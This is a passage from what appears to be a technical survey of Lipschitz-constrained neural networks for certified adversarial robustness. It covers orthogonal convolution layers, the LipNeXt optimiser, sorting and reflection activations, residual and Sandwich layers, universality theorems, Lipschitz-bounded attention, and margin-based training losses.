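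Cayley, LOT and BRO layers take the Fourier transform of the image and the kernel, apply an orthogonalizing map to the kernel's matrix at each frequency, multiply by the transformed image, and transform back. Computation grows with the number of pixels times the cube of the number of channels. Trockman and Kolter's Cayley layers took between half and four times as long as the main earlier method, depending on the architecture. In 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of output to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001 for layers that did not reduce the number of channels.

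The mapped kernel generally covers the whole image, even if θ describes a 3×3 kernel. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 64 channels has 36,864 weights, whereas the frequency matrices for a 32×32 image have about 4.2 million complex entries, half of them redundant. Implementations therefore keep the layer in the frequency domain and transform every image there and back. LOT also pads the image with zeros beforehand and crops the result so that opposite edges do not mix, and neither step can increase distances.

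### Convolutions built from small kernels

The block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), which *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* introduced in 2019, builds an orthogonal kernel directly. Its basic piece is a convolution that looks at only two neighbouring pixels. Let N be a projection matrix, with N = Nᵀ = N², and let x_i be the vector of channel values at position i along a row. The output is

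y_i = N x_i + (I − N) x_{i+1}.

The two terms are perpendicular, so ‖y_i‖² = ‖N x_i‖² + ‖(I − N) x_{i+1}‖². In the sum over a row that wraps around, each pixel contributes ‖N x_i‖² and ‖(I − N) x_i‖² once each. These add up to ‖x_i‖², so the norm of the whole row is unchanged.

A horizontal piece has a 1×2 kernel and a vertical piece has a 2×1 kernel. Convolving the kernels of successive pieces together gives one larger kernel, so a 3×3 orthogonal kernel requires two horizontal pieces, two vertical pieces and one orthogonal matrix applied at every pixel. BCOP obtains the projections and the orthogonal matrix by Björck orthogonalisation. This work does not depend on the image size, but a k×k kernel requires orthogonalising 2k − 1 matrices. BCOP cannot produce every orthogonal k×k convolution.

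AOL also works on the kernel. It rescales each input channel by a single factor, computed only from the overlaps between the kernel and shifted copies of itself. The resulting layer is 1-Lipschitz with either zero or circular padding.

SOC replaces the powers of A with repeated convolutions. In the original implementation, the layer convolves the image with a skew-symmetric kernel, convolves the result again, and adds up the terms of the series. SOC doesn't need a Fourier transform, but one SOC layer takes as much computation as several ordinary ones.

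### What remains to compute after training

Once training ends, θ is fixed, so software can often compute Φ(θ) once and store it. How much computation this saves depends on where the map operates. In the table, A is again θ − θᵀ.

| Layer | Weight matrix W | Work for each image after training |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | One ordinary convolution |
| BCOP | Fused projections and one orthogonal matrix | One ordinary convolution |
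| AOL | θD | One ordinary convolution |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Fourier transforms and stored matrices |
| LOT | (θθᵀ)^(−1/2) θ | Fourier transforms and stored matrices |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Fourier transforms and stored matrices |
| SOC | exp(A) | The whole series of convolutions |
| Cholesky | L⁻¹θ | One stored matrix (fully connected layers) |

Brau and colleagues note that the original form of SOC, unlike the other methods that work on the kernel, recomputes its series for every input. They list Cholesky orthogonalisation only for fully connected layers. Storing the finished matrices can also improve accuracy. For example, Xu and colleagues run Newton's method once in 64-bit arithmetic after training, then convert the matrices back to 32 bits.

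### AOC and the Orthogonium library

Modern image networks use several variants of convolution that most of these layers do not support directly. One variant, convolution with stride s, computes an output only at every s-th position, which shrinks the image. Most orthogonal layers imitate it by stacking each s × s block of pixels into extra channels, which multiplies the number of input channels by s². Orthogonalisation time grows with the cube of the number of channels, so it can become s⁶ times slower, which is 64 times for a stride of 2.

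Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, solve this with AOC, a method that fuses a BCOP kernel with a kernel exactly as wide as the stride. The patches covered by the second kernel do not overlap, so applying an orthogonal matrix to each patch makes that whole convolution orthogonal. AOC builds a 3×3 convolution with stride 2 from a 2×2 BCOP kernel followed by a 2×2 kernel with stride 2. The number of channels between the two kernels must be chosen so that one does not expand the number of dimensions while the other reduces it, or the fused layer may not be orthogonal.

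The other variants follow more easily:

- A grouped convolution divides the channels into separate groups, and it is orthogonal exactly when the convolution within each group is. BCOP needs at least two channels per group, because the only projections on a single channel are 0 and 1.
- A dilated convolution spreads the kernel's weights apart. It stays orthogonal if the circular padding is adjusted to match.
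- A transposed convolution enlarges the image again. Its matrix is the transpose of an orthogonal one.

AOC computes its kernel once per batch of images. It also fuses the small kernels in parallel, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the kernel size. The table shows running times for a ResNet-34 on 224×224 images in batches of 128, as multiples of the time for ordinary convolutions.

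| Layer | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AOC | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| BCOP | 2.85 | 1.25 |
| Cayley | 4.27 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 4.86 | 8.55 |

With 512 images per batch, AOC's training time falls to 1.13 times that of the ordinary network. AOC's advantage is that it allows a larger network or more training with the same amount of compute. It does not enlarge the set of functions that BCOP layers can represent.

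The same group released AOC in an open-source PyTorch library, described in *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025). The library gives the published layers a common interface, so a researcher can swap one for another by changing a line of code. For fully connected layers, it offers the Björck, exponential, Cayley, Cholesky and Gram–Schmidt methods. For convolutions, it offers AOC, AOL, a new version of SOC and some residual layers, with support for strides, groups and dilation.

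Orthogonium's version of SOC first adds up the powers of the kernel, then applies the sum to the image as a single convolution. With terms up to the fourth power, a 3×3 kernel grows to 9×9. Software handles large kernels less efficiently, which limits the speedup, but training stores only one intermediate image per layer. The library also tests its layers by computing the singular values of the full layer matrix on small images. This testing uncovered an error in earlier published code.

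### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt omits Φ, which all the methods so far place inside the network. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser keeps them orthogonal as it updates them. Orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a curved surface in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step moves the weights off it.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss. Any small change to X can be written as XS for some matrix S. To first order, the change keeps X orthogonal only if S is skew-symmetric. The optimiser therefore removes the symmetric part and keeps the projected gradient

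G − X · ½(XᵀG + GᵀX) = XK, with K = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX).

It then takes a step of size η by multiplying X by a matrix exponential:

X ← X · exp(−ηK).

(Hu and colleagues include an extra factor of ½, which only rescales η.) Since K is skew-symmetric, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with X.

For example, let X = I and let G have rows (0.3, 1) and (0, 0.5). An ordinary step of size 0.1 gives a matrix with rows (0.97, −0.1) and (0, 0.95). Its first column has length 0.97, so the matrix is no longer orthogonal. The projection discards the part of G that would shrink the coordinates and leaves K with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The new step rotates X by 0.05 radians, or about 2.9 degrees.

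LipNeXt applies this idea within Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry. The paper's printed algorithm omits the step that makes the update skew-symmetric, although the general formula includes it. Without that step, the exponential would not be orthogonal.

### A cheap exponential and a correction every epoch

Computing a full matrix exponential for every layer at every step would be too slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent is usually tiny and a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms from the Frobenius norm of the exponent. They stop at the squared term when the norm is below 0.05, at the cubed term below 0.25, and at the fourth power below 1, and compute the full exponential only for larger norms. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. SOC cannot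 save as much computation this way, because its series has to produce the whole weight matrix, while LipNeXt's produces only a small change to it.

Stopping the series at the square still stretches vectors slightly, as the formula from the SOC example shows. With a Frobenius norm below 0.05, the stretch is less than two parts in ten million per step. A thousand such steps could add up to at most about 0.02% in exact arithmetic. The longer series shrink vectors slightly instead.

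To stop these errors from accumulating, the optimiser computes a singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of each epoch and replaces X with UVᵀ, the polar factor that LOT computes at every step. This reset matters because the certificate assumes a spectral norm of at most 1.

LipNeXt also adapts a method called Lookahead, which every few steps moves the weights back to halfway between their current and earlier values. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation multiplies the length of every vector by 0.71. LipNeXt instead adds up the recent skew-symmetric updates, returns to the earlier matrix, and applies half the total. Removing either Lookahead or the reset lowers accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 73.2% with both, 72.3% without the reset and 72.4%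 without Lookahead.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

This optimiser works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. To mix information between pixels, it shifts one sixteenth of the image's channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. Values that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge. The shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length exactly, and it has no weights to learn.

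Each block adds a learned number to every pixel position, then computes

RᵀS(Rx),

where S is the shift and R is an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels at each pixel. A second orthogonal matrix M and a simple 1-Lipschitz activation follow. R lets each block choose which combinations of channels to move. With 32 blocks and 4,096 channels, the matrices R and M together have about 1.07 billion entries.

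Hu and colleagues justify the change with a theorem about convolutions on a single channel with circular padding. Such a convolution preserves the length of every image if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. A depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately and is common in modern networks, therefore gains nothing from more weights if it has to preserve length.

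The theorem needs one more condition, that the image is large enough compared with the kernel. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length although all three weights are nonzero. The published proof misses this case because it assumes an inequality holds with equality. The theorem is true for a k×k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels in each direction, which is only 5 pixels for a 3×3 kernel.

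The one-dimensional case shows why. A convolution preserves length only if its kernel is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had two or more nonzero weights, we could shift a copy until its first nonzero weight lined up with the original's last. On a large enough ring, no other nonzero weights would overlap, so the dot product would be the product of those two weights, which is not zero.

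Convolutions that combine several channels are much less restricted, as BCOP shows. LipNeXt's operation is closely related to BCOP's basic piece. If S moves some channels by one pixel in a single direction, then RᵀSR is a BCOP piece whose projection N selects the combinations of channels that stay in place. LipNeXt fixes how many channels move and learns only R. It uses depth instead of larger kernels to spread information, which can travel ten pixels after ten blocks.

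An experiment on CIFAR-10 shows how much the network depends on the shifts. Without them, Rᵀ and R cancel and each block processes every pixel separately.

| Channels shifted | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| One quarter | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| All | 79.0% | 67.4% |

Moving every channel also lowers accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network then loses information about where features originally were. Position information also seems to explain why the better padding method depends on whether the network has learned position values. Without them, filling the edges with zeros gave slightly higher clean accuracy than wrapping around (84.5% against 84.3%). With them, wrapping around was better (85.0% against 84.6%). Zeros mark the border of the image, which helps a network that has no other information about position, but values pushed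 over the edge are lost and the layer no longer preserves length.

Leaving out Φ and the Fourier transforms makes large networks practical to train. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet sometimes overflowed. BRO can't fully use such formats because it computes with complex numbers. On eight H100 graphics processors, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass over ImageNet, while a BRO network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes.

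## Activations, residual blocks and attention: what a Lipschitz-bounded network can represent

Without activations between them, orthogonal layers compose into a single linear map, which can represent only flat decision boundaries. ReLU, the usual activation, is 1-Lipschitz, so it keeps every certificate valid, but it makes many certificates much smaller than they need to be.

### Gradient attenuation

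The ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so it turns the vector (−2, 1, −4, 3), of length √30 ≈ 5.48, into (0, 1, 0, 3), of length √10 ≈ 3.16. Backpropagation also sets the gradient to zero at the two inactive neurons. Over many layers, the network's slope can fall far below the allowed limit of 1. This loss, called gradient attenuation, makes certified radii smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary.

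The absolute value is the simplest function that shows the problem. A classifier that separates the numbers with |x| > 1 from the rest has the signed distance function |x| − 1. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the first-layer weights (1, −1) and the second-layer weights (1, 1) each have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both by √2 to meet the norm limit of 1 gives |x|/2. The score (|x| − 1)/2 gives the same decisions, but at x = 3 it certifies a radius of only 1, although the nearest boundary is 2 away.

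With one hidden layer, no other choice of weights helps. Let neuron i compute ReLU(u_i x + b_i) and let v_i be its output weight. The slope of the output changes by |u_i v_i| where this neuron switches on. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most ‖u‖‖v‖, which is at most 1. The slope of |x| jumps by 2, from −1 to 1, so the network cannot represent it.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a general version for any depth. It covers networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and nondecreasing 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each entry separately. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function.

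In a ReLU network whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz, backpropagation never lengthens the gradient, so if the gradient has length 1 at the input, no layer can have shortened it. An inactive neuron blocks any gradient it receives, so every inactive neuron must have received a gradient of zero. At a point where one neuron switches on and no other neuron changes, the gradient reaching that neuron from the later layers is the same on both sides. It is zero on the inactive side, so it is also zero on the active side, and the switch puts no kink in the output.

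Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict in training. Under a tight norm limit, most activations in ReLU networks stayed positive, which preserved the gradient but made the networks nearly linear. The weight matrices were not the obstacle, because a second theorem in the paper shows that if a norm-limited network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

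### GroupSort and MaxMin

Anil and colleagues proposed an activation that rearranges its inputs and discards nothing. GroupSort splits the entries of a vector into groups of equal size and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, or MinMax in some papers:

MaxMin(z₁, z₂) = (max(z₁, z₂), min(z₁, z₂)).

MaxMin turns (−2, 1, −4, 3) into (1, −2, 3, −4), and sorting all four entries as a single group gives (3, 1, −2, −4). The length stays at √30 in both cases. Backpropagation reverses the reordering for the gradient's entries, so the gradient keeps its length too.

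Sorting is also 1-Lipschitz. Sorting two vectors leaves their norms unchanged and never decreases their dot product, because it pairs large entries with large ones. Since ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, the distance between them cannot grow.

With MaxMin, a norm-limited network can represent the absolute value exactly:

1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2. Its spectral norm is 1.
2. MaxMin gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
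3. The last layer multiplies by (1, −1)/√2, which also has norm 1, and the result is |x|.

A network with MaxMin activations can represent anything that one with ReLU activations can. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can recover the ReLU. Pairing each entry with a zero and keeping the larger of the two does this without raising any norm.

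Sorting larger groups does not extend the range of functions either. A full sort can imitate MaxMin if suitable constants are added first and subtracted afterward. Adding (10, 10, 0, 0) to the example (−2, 1, −4, 3) gives (8, 11, −4, 3), which sorts to (11, 8, 3, −4), and subtracting the constants leaves the MaxMin output, (1, −2, 3, −4). Conversely, enough MaxMin layers can sort a whole vector by repeatedly swapping pairs. Anil and colleagues found that a full sort can represent some functions more compactly but is often harder to train. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) reports that two-layer networks with a full sort easily fitted toy functions that took several layers with MaxMin.

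### Reflections and β-Abs

The theorem does not apply to the absolute value because that function decreases for negative inputs. Applied to one coordinate, the absolute value folds space along a plane, reflecting one side onto the other. An orthogonal layer before it can place the fold along any plane.

Householder activations, which Singla, Singla and Feizi introduced in the 2021 paper that proposed last-layer normalisation, make the fold itself trainable. For a learned vector v of length 1, the activation is

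σ(z) = z if v·z > 0, and σ(z) = z − 2(v·z)v otherwise.

The second case reflects z across the plane perpendicular to v. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the input (2, 1) is unchanged because v·z = 2 is positive. For (1, −2), v·z = −1, so the output is (1, −2) + 2v = (2.2, −0.4). This input and its output both have length √5. Choosing v = (1, 0) replaces the first coordinate with its absolute value, and v = (1, −1)/√2 gives MaxMin.

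A piecewise linear activation that preserves length can only kink by reflecting across a plane. Suppose it applies one orthogonal matrix on one side of a plane and a different one on the other. For the activation to be continuous, both matrices must give the same result for every vector in the plane. Two different orthogonal matrices can do this only if they differ by a reflection across that plane.

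LipNeXt uses β-Abs, a simpler activation that takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the entries:

β-Abs(z)_i = |z_i| if i ≤ βd, and z_i otherwise,

where d is the number of entries. For (−2, 1, −4, 3), β = 0.5 gives (2, 1, −4, 3) and β = 0.75 gives (2, 1, 4, 3).

Hu and colleagues prove that MaxMin is equivalent to applying β-Abs with β = 0.5 between two rotations. For one pair of entries, let R be the rotation by 45 degrees, with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Then MaxMin(z) = Rᵀ β-Abs(Rz). For example, R turns (−2, 1) into (−3, −1)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (3, −1)/√2, and Rᵀ turns this into (1, −2), the sorted pair. The orthogonal matrices on either side of the activation can absorb R and Rᵀ, so networks with either activation can represent the same functions.

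Changing β had a small effect in LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.44 points, so these differences could be due to chance, although the order was the same on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues suggest that β = 1 does worse because it lets no entry pass through unchanged.

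Pooling can weaken the signal too. Averaging a channel over 64 positions has a Lipschitz constant of 1/8. LipNeXt instead takes the L2 norm of each channel over all positions, which has a constant of 1. If the channel has the value 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1/64, while the L2 norm is 1.

### Which functions sorting networks can approximate

Representing |x| is a minimum requirement. A stronger one is universality, the ability to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Anil and colleagues prove it for GroupSort networks with a variant of a classical result, the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It concerns a set A of scalar 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact set, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It has two conditions:

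- If f and g are in A, so are their maximum and minimum at each point.
- For any two points x and y, and any numbers a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in A equals a at x and b at y.

The conclusion is that for every 1-Lipschitz function f and every tolerance t > 0, some function in A stays within t of f everywhere. The proof builds this function from maxima and minima:

1. Fix x. For each y, choose a function in A that agrees with f at both x and y. It stays above f − t in some neighbourhood of y.
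2. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the compact set. The maximum of their functions is above f − t everywhere and still equals f at x, so it is below f + t near x.
3. Do this for every x. Finitely many neighbourhoods again cover the set, and the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within t of f everywhere.

Linear functions satisfy the second condition, because one can rise from a to b along the line from x to y without exceeding slope 1. The choice of norm matters for the first condition. To compute the maximum of f and g, a network has to hold both values at once, and the pair (f, g) can move √2 times as far as the input in the L2 norm. In the |x| example, the last layer recovered this factor because the minimum, −|x|, was as useful as the maximum, but in general the minimum may be useless.

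In the maximum norm, a network can carry more functions without increasing its Lipschitz bound, since the largest change among them is still at most the change in the input. Brau and colleagues point out that the universality result is for this norm and does not immediately transfer to the L2 norm used for the certificates.

*Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving partial differential equations, uses networks that measure the input in the L2 norm and limit the hidden layers in the maximum norm. Their scalar output is 1-Lipschitz in L2 distance, and they can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a cube. The proof does not cover networks with orthogonal hidden layers, which most certified classifiers use.

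### Residual layers: CPL and SLL

A skip connection offers another way to keep the gradient's length, even with the ReLU. Meunier and colleagues' convex potential layer (CPL), from 2022, computes

x − c · θ · ReLU(θᵀx + b), with c = 2/‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. The simple bound for a residual block, 1 + Lip(g), would allow a constant of up to 3. The true constant is at most 1, because the layer subtracts its second term and uses θ twice.

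Take two inputs that differ by Δ. Let a = θᵀΔ be the difference between the values that enter the ReLU, and let z be the difference between the values that leave it. As in LipSDP, z_i(a_i − z_i) ≥ 0 for each neuron, so z·a ≥ ‖z‖². The outputs of the layer differ by Δ − cθz, and

‖Δ − cθz‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2c(z·a) + c²‖θz‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − c(2 − c‖θ‖²)‖z‖².

The last term is never positive as long as c is between 0 and 2/‖θ‖², so the distance cannot grow. The same proof works for any nondecreasing 1-Lipschitz activation. The layer gets its name from the fact that θ · ReLU(θᵀx + b) is the gradient of a convex function, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent. A small enough gradient descent step on a convex function never moves two points farther apart.

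With θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, which a plain norm-limited ReLU network cannot represent. More generally, if b = 0 and θ is a single column equal to −v, where v has length 1, the layer leaves x unchanged when v·x > 0 and reflects it otherwise. This is a Householder activation, and since MaxMin is one too, it is also a special case of CPL.

CPL scales all its neurons by the same factor, 2/‖θ‖². If power iteration underestimates ‖θ‖, the step is too long and the layer may no longer be 1-Lipschitz. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no spectral norm. It gives each neuron its own factor:

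x − 2θT⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b), with T diagonal and T_ii = Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij.

These row sums are the ones AOL uses to rescale columns, and the proof for AOL showed that ‖θw‖² ≤ w·Tw for every vector w. Setting w = T⁻¹z gives ‖θT⁻¹z‖² ≤ z·T⁻¹z. Since T⁻¹ is diagonal and positive, the ReLU inequality also gives z·T⁻¹a ≥ z·T⁻¹z. Therefore

‖Δ − 2θT⁻¹z‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − 4z·T⁻¹a + 4z·T⁻¹z ≤ ‖Δ‖².

For the columns (2, 2) and (1, −0.5) from the AOL example, ‖θ‖² is about 8.14, so CPL multiplies both neurons by 0.246. The row sums are 9 and 2.25, so SLL multiplies the neurons by 0.222 and 0.889. The second neuron's multiplier is more than three times as large as in CPL, and the first's is only slightly smaller. The full version of SLL also learns a positive number q_i for each neuron and weights the terms of the row sums by q_j/q_i, which lets training raise one neuron's multiplier while lowering others.

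### The Sandwich layer

CPL and SLL add a correction to x, so their inputs and outputs have the same size. Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer, from 2023, has no skip connection and can change the size. It puts the activation between two matrices that are constrained together. With the ReLU, and leaving out a learned scaling of the neurons, it can be written as

2Aᵀ ReLU(Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

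An extended Cayley transform produces A and B from unconstrained parameters. The product of the norms only guarantees a constant of 2, but the constraint guarantees 1. With Δ and z as before and p = Bᵀz, the ReLU inequality says ‖z‖² ≤ z·BΔ = p·Δ, so

‖2Aᵀz‖² = 4‖z‖² − 4‖p‖² ≤ 4p·Δ − 4‖p‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − 2p‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖².

For A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2 and B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, the condition holds and the layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. When each layer had its own limit, dividing these weights separately left only half the slope. Constraining the two matrices jointly restores the full slope. The formula in Brau and colleagues' table of layers omits the factor of 2, so the layer is still valid but at most half as steep as it could be.

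### Universality for residual networks

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that residual ReLU networks built from CPL-type layers can approximate every scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm on a compact set. ReLU therefore doesn't prevent a Lipschitz-bounded network with skip connections from approximating these functions.

One of their two proofs is constructive. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear pieces. For instance, max(min(x, 2 − x), 0) is a tent of height 1. If the function is 1-Lipschitz, each piece has a gradient of norm at most 1. The first layer computes all the pieces, and a CPL layer with a single neuron replaces two entries with their maximum and minimum. A chain of such layers therefore computes the function exactly. Piecewise linear functions can approximate any other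 1-Lipschitz function.

Murari and colleagues do not constrain the norm of the first layer in their universality theorem, because a matrix that stacks k slopes of length 1 can have a spectral norm of up to √k. They instead consider only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. Existing implementations limit the first layer's norm to 1, and the theorem does not show that those networks are universal.

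The second theorem removes the gap with a new architecture whose layers all have explicit norm limits. The network keeps a copy of the input, computes one linear piece at a time and stores the running maximum and minimum. Each layer needs d + 3 neurons for an input of size d, or 3,075 for a CIFAR image, however many pieces the function has, but the number of layers grows with the number of pieces. Some intermediate maps can stretch L2 distances, although the full map from the input to the scalar output cannot. Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but neither gives a useful limit on the network's size or shows that training will find those weights.

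The theory is incomplete for classifiers with more than two classes, which usually output a vector of logits. Murari and colleagues show that their residual networks can approximate any vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. A network can stay within 0.001 of a 1-Lipschitz function everywhere and still have small, steep ripples, and the certificate depends on the steepness. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues described universality for vector outputs as unknown.

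The scalar theorems still cover classification in a weaker form. One can build a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each logit and divide the margin by 2 instead of √2, so that a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.354. Bounding the whole logit vector first would give a smaller radius. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* notes that d₁ scalar networks run in parallel can have a joint L2 constant √d₁ times the individual one, so with ten classes the √2 formula would certify only 0.112.

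### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, which dominate language modelling and much of computer vision, split their input into vectors called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token x_i with a weighted average of all the tokens:

y_i = Σ_j p_ij W_V x_j,

where the weights p_ij are the softmax, over j, of the scores (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j)/√d, and d is the size of the vectors.

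Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound because its scores multiply the input by itself, and the attention weights then multiply the input again. The softmax does not cause this. Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is exactly ½, correcting earlier work that gave 1.

With three scalar tokens, 0, s and −s, and query, key and value matrices all equal to 1, the first token's attention scores are all 0, so its output is the average of the tokens, which is 0. If the first token rises slightly, its attention weight shifts from −s towards s, and the slope of its output is 1/3 + 2s²/3. This slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every s. If the tokens are bounded, a constant exists, but it grows with the square of the bound.

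Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz and proposed L2 attention as a replacement. It uses the score −‖W_Q x_i − W_K x_j‖², and their bound requires W_Q and W_K to be the same matrix. In the example with s = 10, the scores become 0, −100 and −100, so the first token gives almost all its weight to itself and the slope is about 1. Large differences between tokens no longer matter because distant tokens have almost no influence. Brau and colleagues note that the bound for L2 attention still gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

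LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, scores tokens by the cosine of the angle between them, which limits the scores however long the vectors are. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by its own standard deviation and so has an unbounded slope near tokens whose entries are all equal. Each residual block gives a small weight to the term it adds to its input. But LipsFormer does not limit its weight matrices during training, so its Lipschitz constant is not fixed in advance. The cosine is Lipschitz near zero only if a small positive number is added to each vector's length, and the official code may set that number to zero.

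### Transformers trained with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the norms of the weights after every training step. They also made three changes to the architecture:

- Each of the N residual blocks outputs a weighted average, as in Parseval networks, here (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)·block(x).
- Attention divides its scores by d instead of √d, which keeps it 1-Lipschitz for tokens of norm at most 1, after a further division by 3.
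- There is no layer normalisation, and a rescaled activation has a slope of at most 1.

The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict internet text. The table gives the bound and the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% |
| Weight norms at most 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms at most 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
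| Weight norms at most 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |

The model that matched the ordinary transformer also trained on four times as much text. Its Lipschitz bound is too large to be useful for certification, since even a margin of a million would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁵⁷. The bound is so large because larger weights allow larger token vectors, the slope of attention grows with the size of those vectors, and these effects multiply across layers. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. On the much smaller task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy.

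Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by the largest root-mean-square change in any one token, so even the small bounds are not L2 bounds. For layers whose input and output tokens have the same dimension, converting to the L2 norm of the whole sequence can multiply the constant by the square root of the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, a bound of 10 could become 320.

A newer approach treats attention as a step of gradient descent, as CPL does with an ordinary layer. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the layer

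x − η Σ_j p_j A y_j,

where the y_j are the other tokens, called the context, and the weights p_j are the softmax of the scores x·Ay_j. The sum is the gradient of the convex function log Σ_j exp(x·Ay_j). The slope of that gradient is the covariance of the vectors Ay_j under the weights p_j, which cannot exceed the largest ‖Ay_j‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that number, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x. With the context 0, s and −s, A = 1 and η = 2/s², its slope at x = 0 is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 for every s.

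This guarantee holds for a fixed context. In an image, an attacker can change every patch at once, so a certificate also has to bound the effect of changing the context. Furuya and colleagues prove that this effect has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant depends on the range of the tokens and the number of layers. They also prove that this class of transformers is universal, again for scalar outputs.

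Furuya and colleagues list several papers that use Lipschitz bounds to certify vision transformers, but as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues kept the transformer's alternation between mixing positions and mixing channels but replaced attention with fixed shifts, because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound.

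## Losses and data: trading clean accuracy for certified radius

Every certificate from a 1-Lipschitz network is valid, but Brau and colleagues warn that the certified radii can be close to zero if the network is trained without regard to the margin. The size of the radii depends heavily on the training loss and data.

### Why ordinary cross-entropy is not enough

An ordinary network can raise its margins by scaling up its logits. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the distances between images limit the margins. Suppose a truck image and a car image are a distance D apart, and the network classifies both correctly with margins M and M′. Between the two images, the lead of truck over car falls from at least M to at most −M′. It can change by at most √2 · D, so

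M + M′ ≤ √2 · D.

If D = 0.849, the two margins add up to at most 1.2, so a larger margin for the truck leaves less for the car.

For a two-class network, the cross-entropy at margin M is log(1 + e^(−M)). The size of its slope, 1/(1 + e^M), measures how strongly training pushes the margin up. Suppose a truck image has a margin of 1.1 and a car image has a margin of 0.1, which gives certified radii of 0.778 and 0.071. The push is 0.25 on the truck and 0.48 on the car, less than twice as strong even though the car is close to the boundary. Moving the boundary to the midpoint would give both images a margin of 0.6 and certify both at radius 108/255, but it would reduce the total loss only from 0.932 to 0.875.

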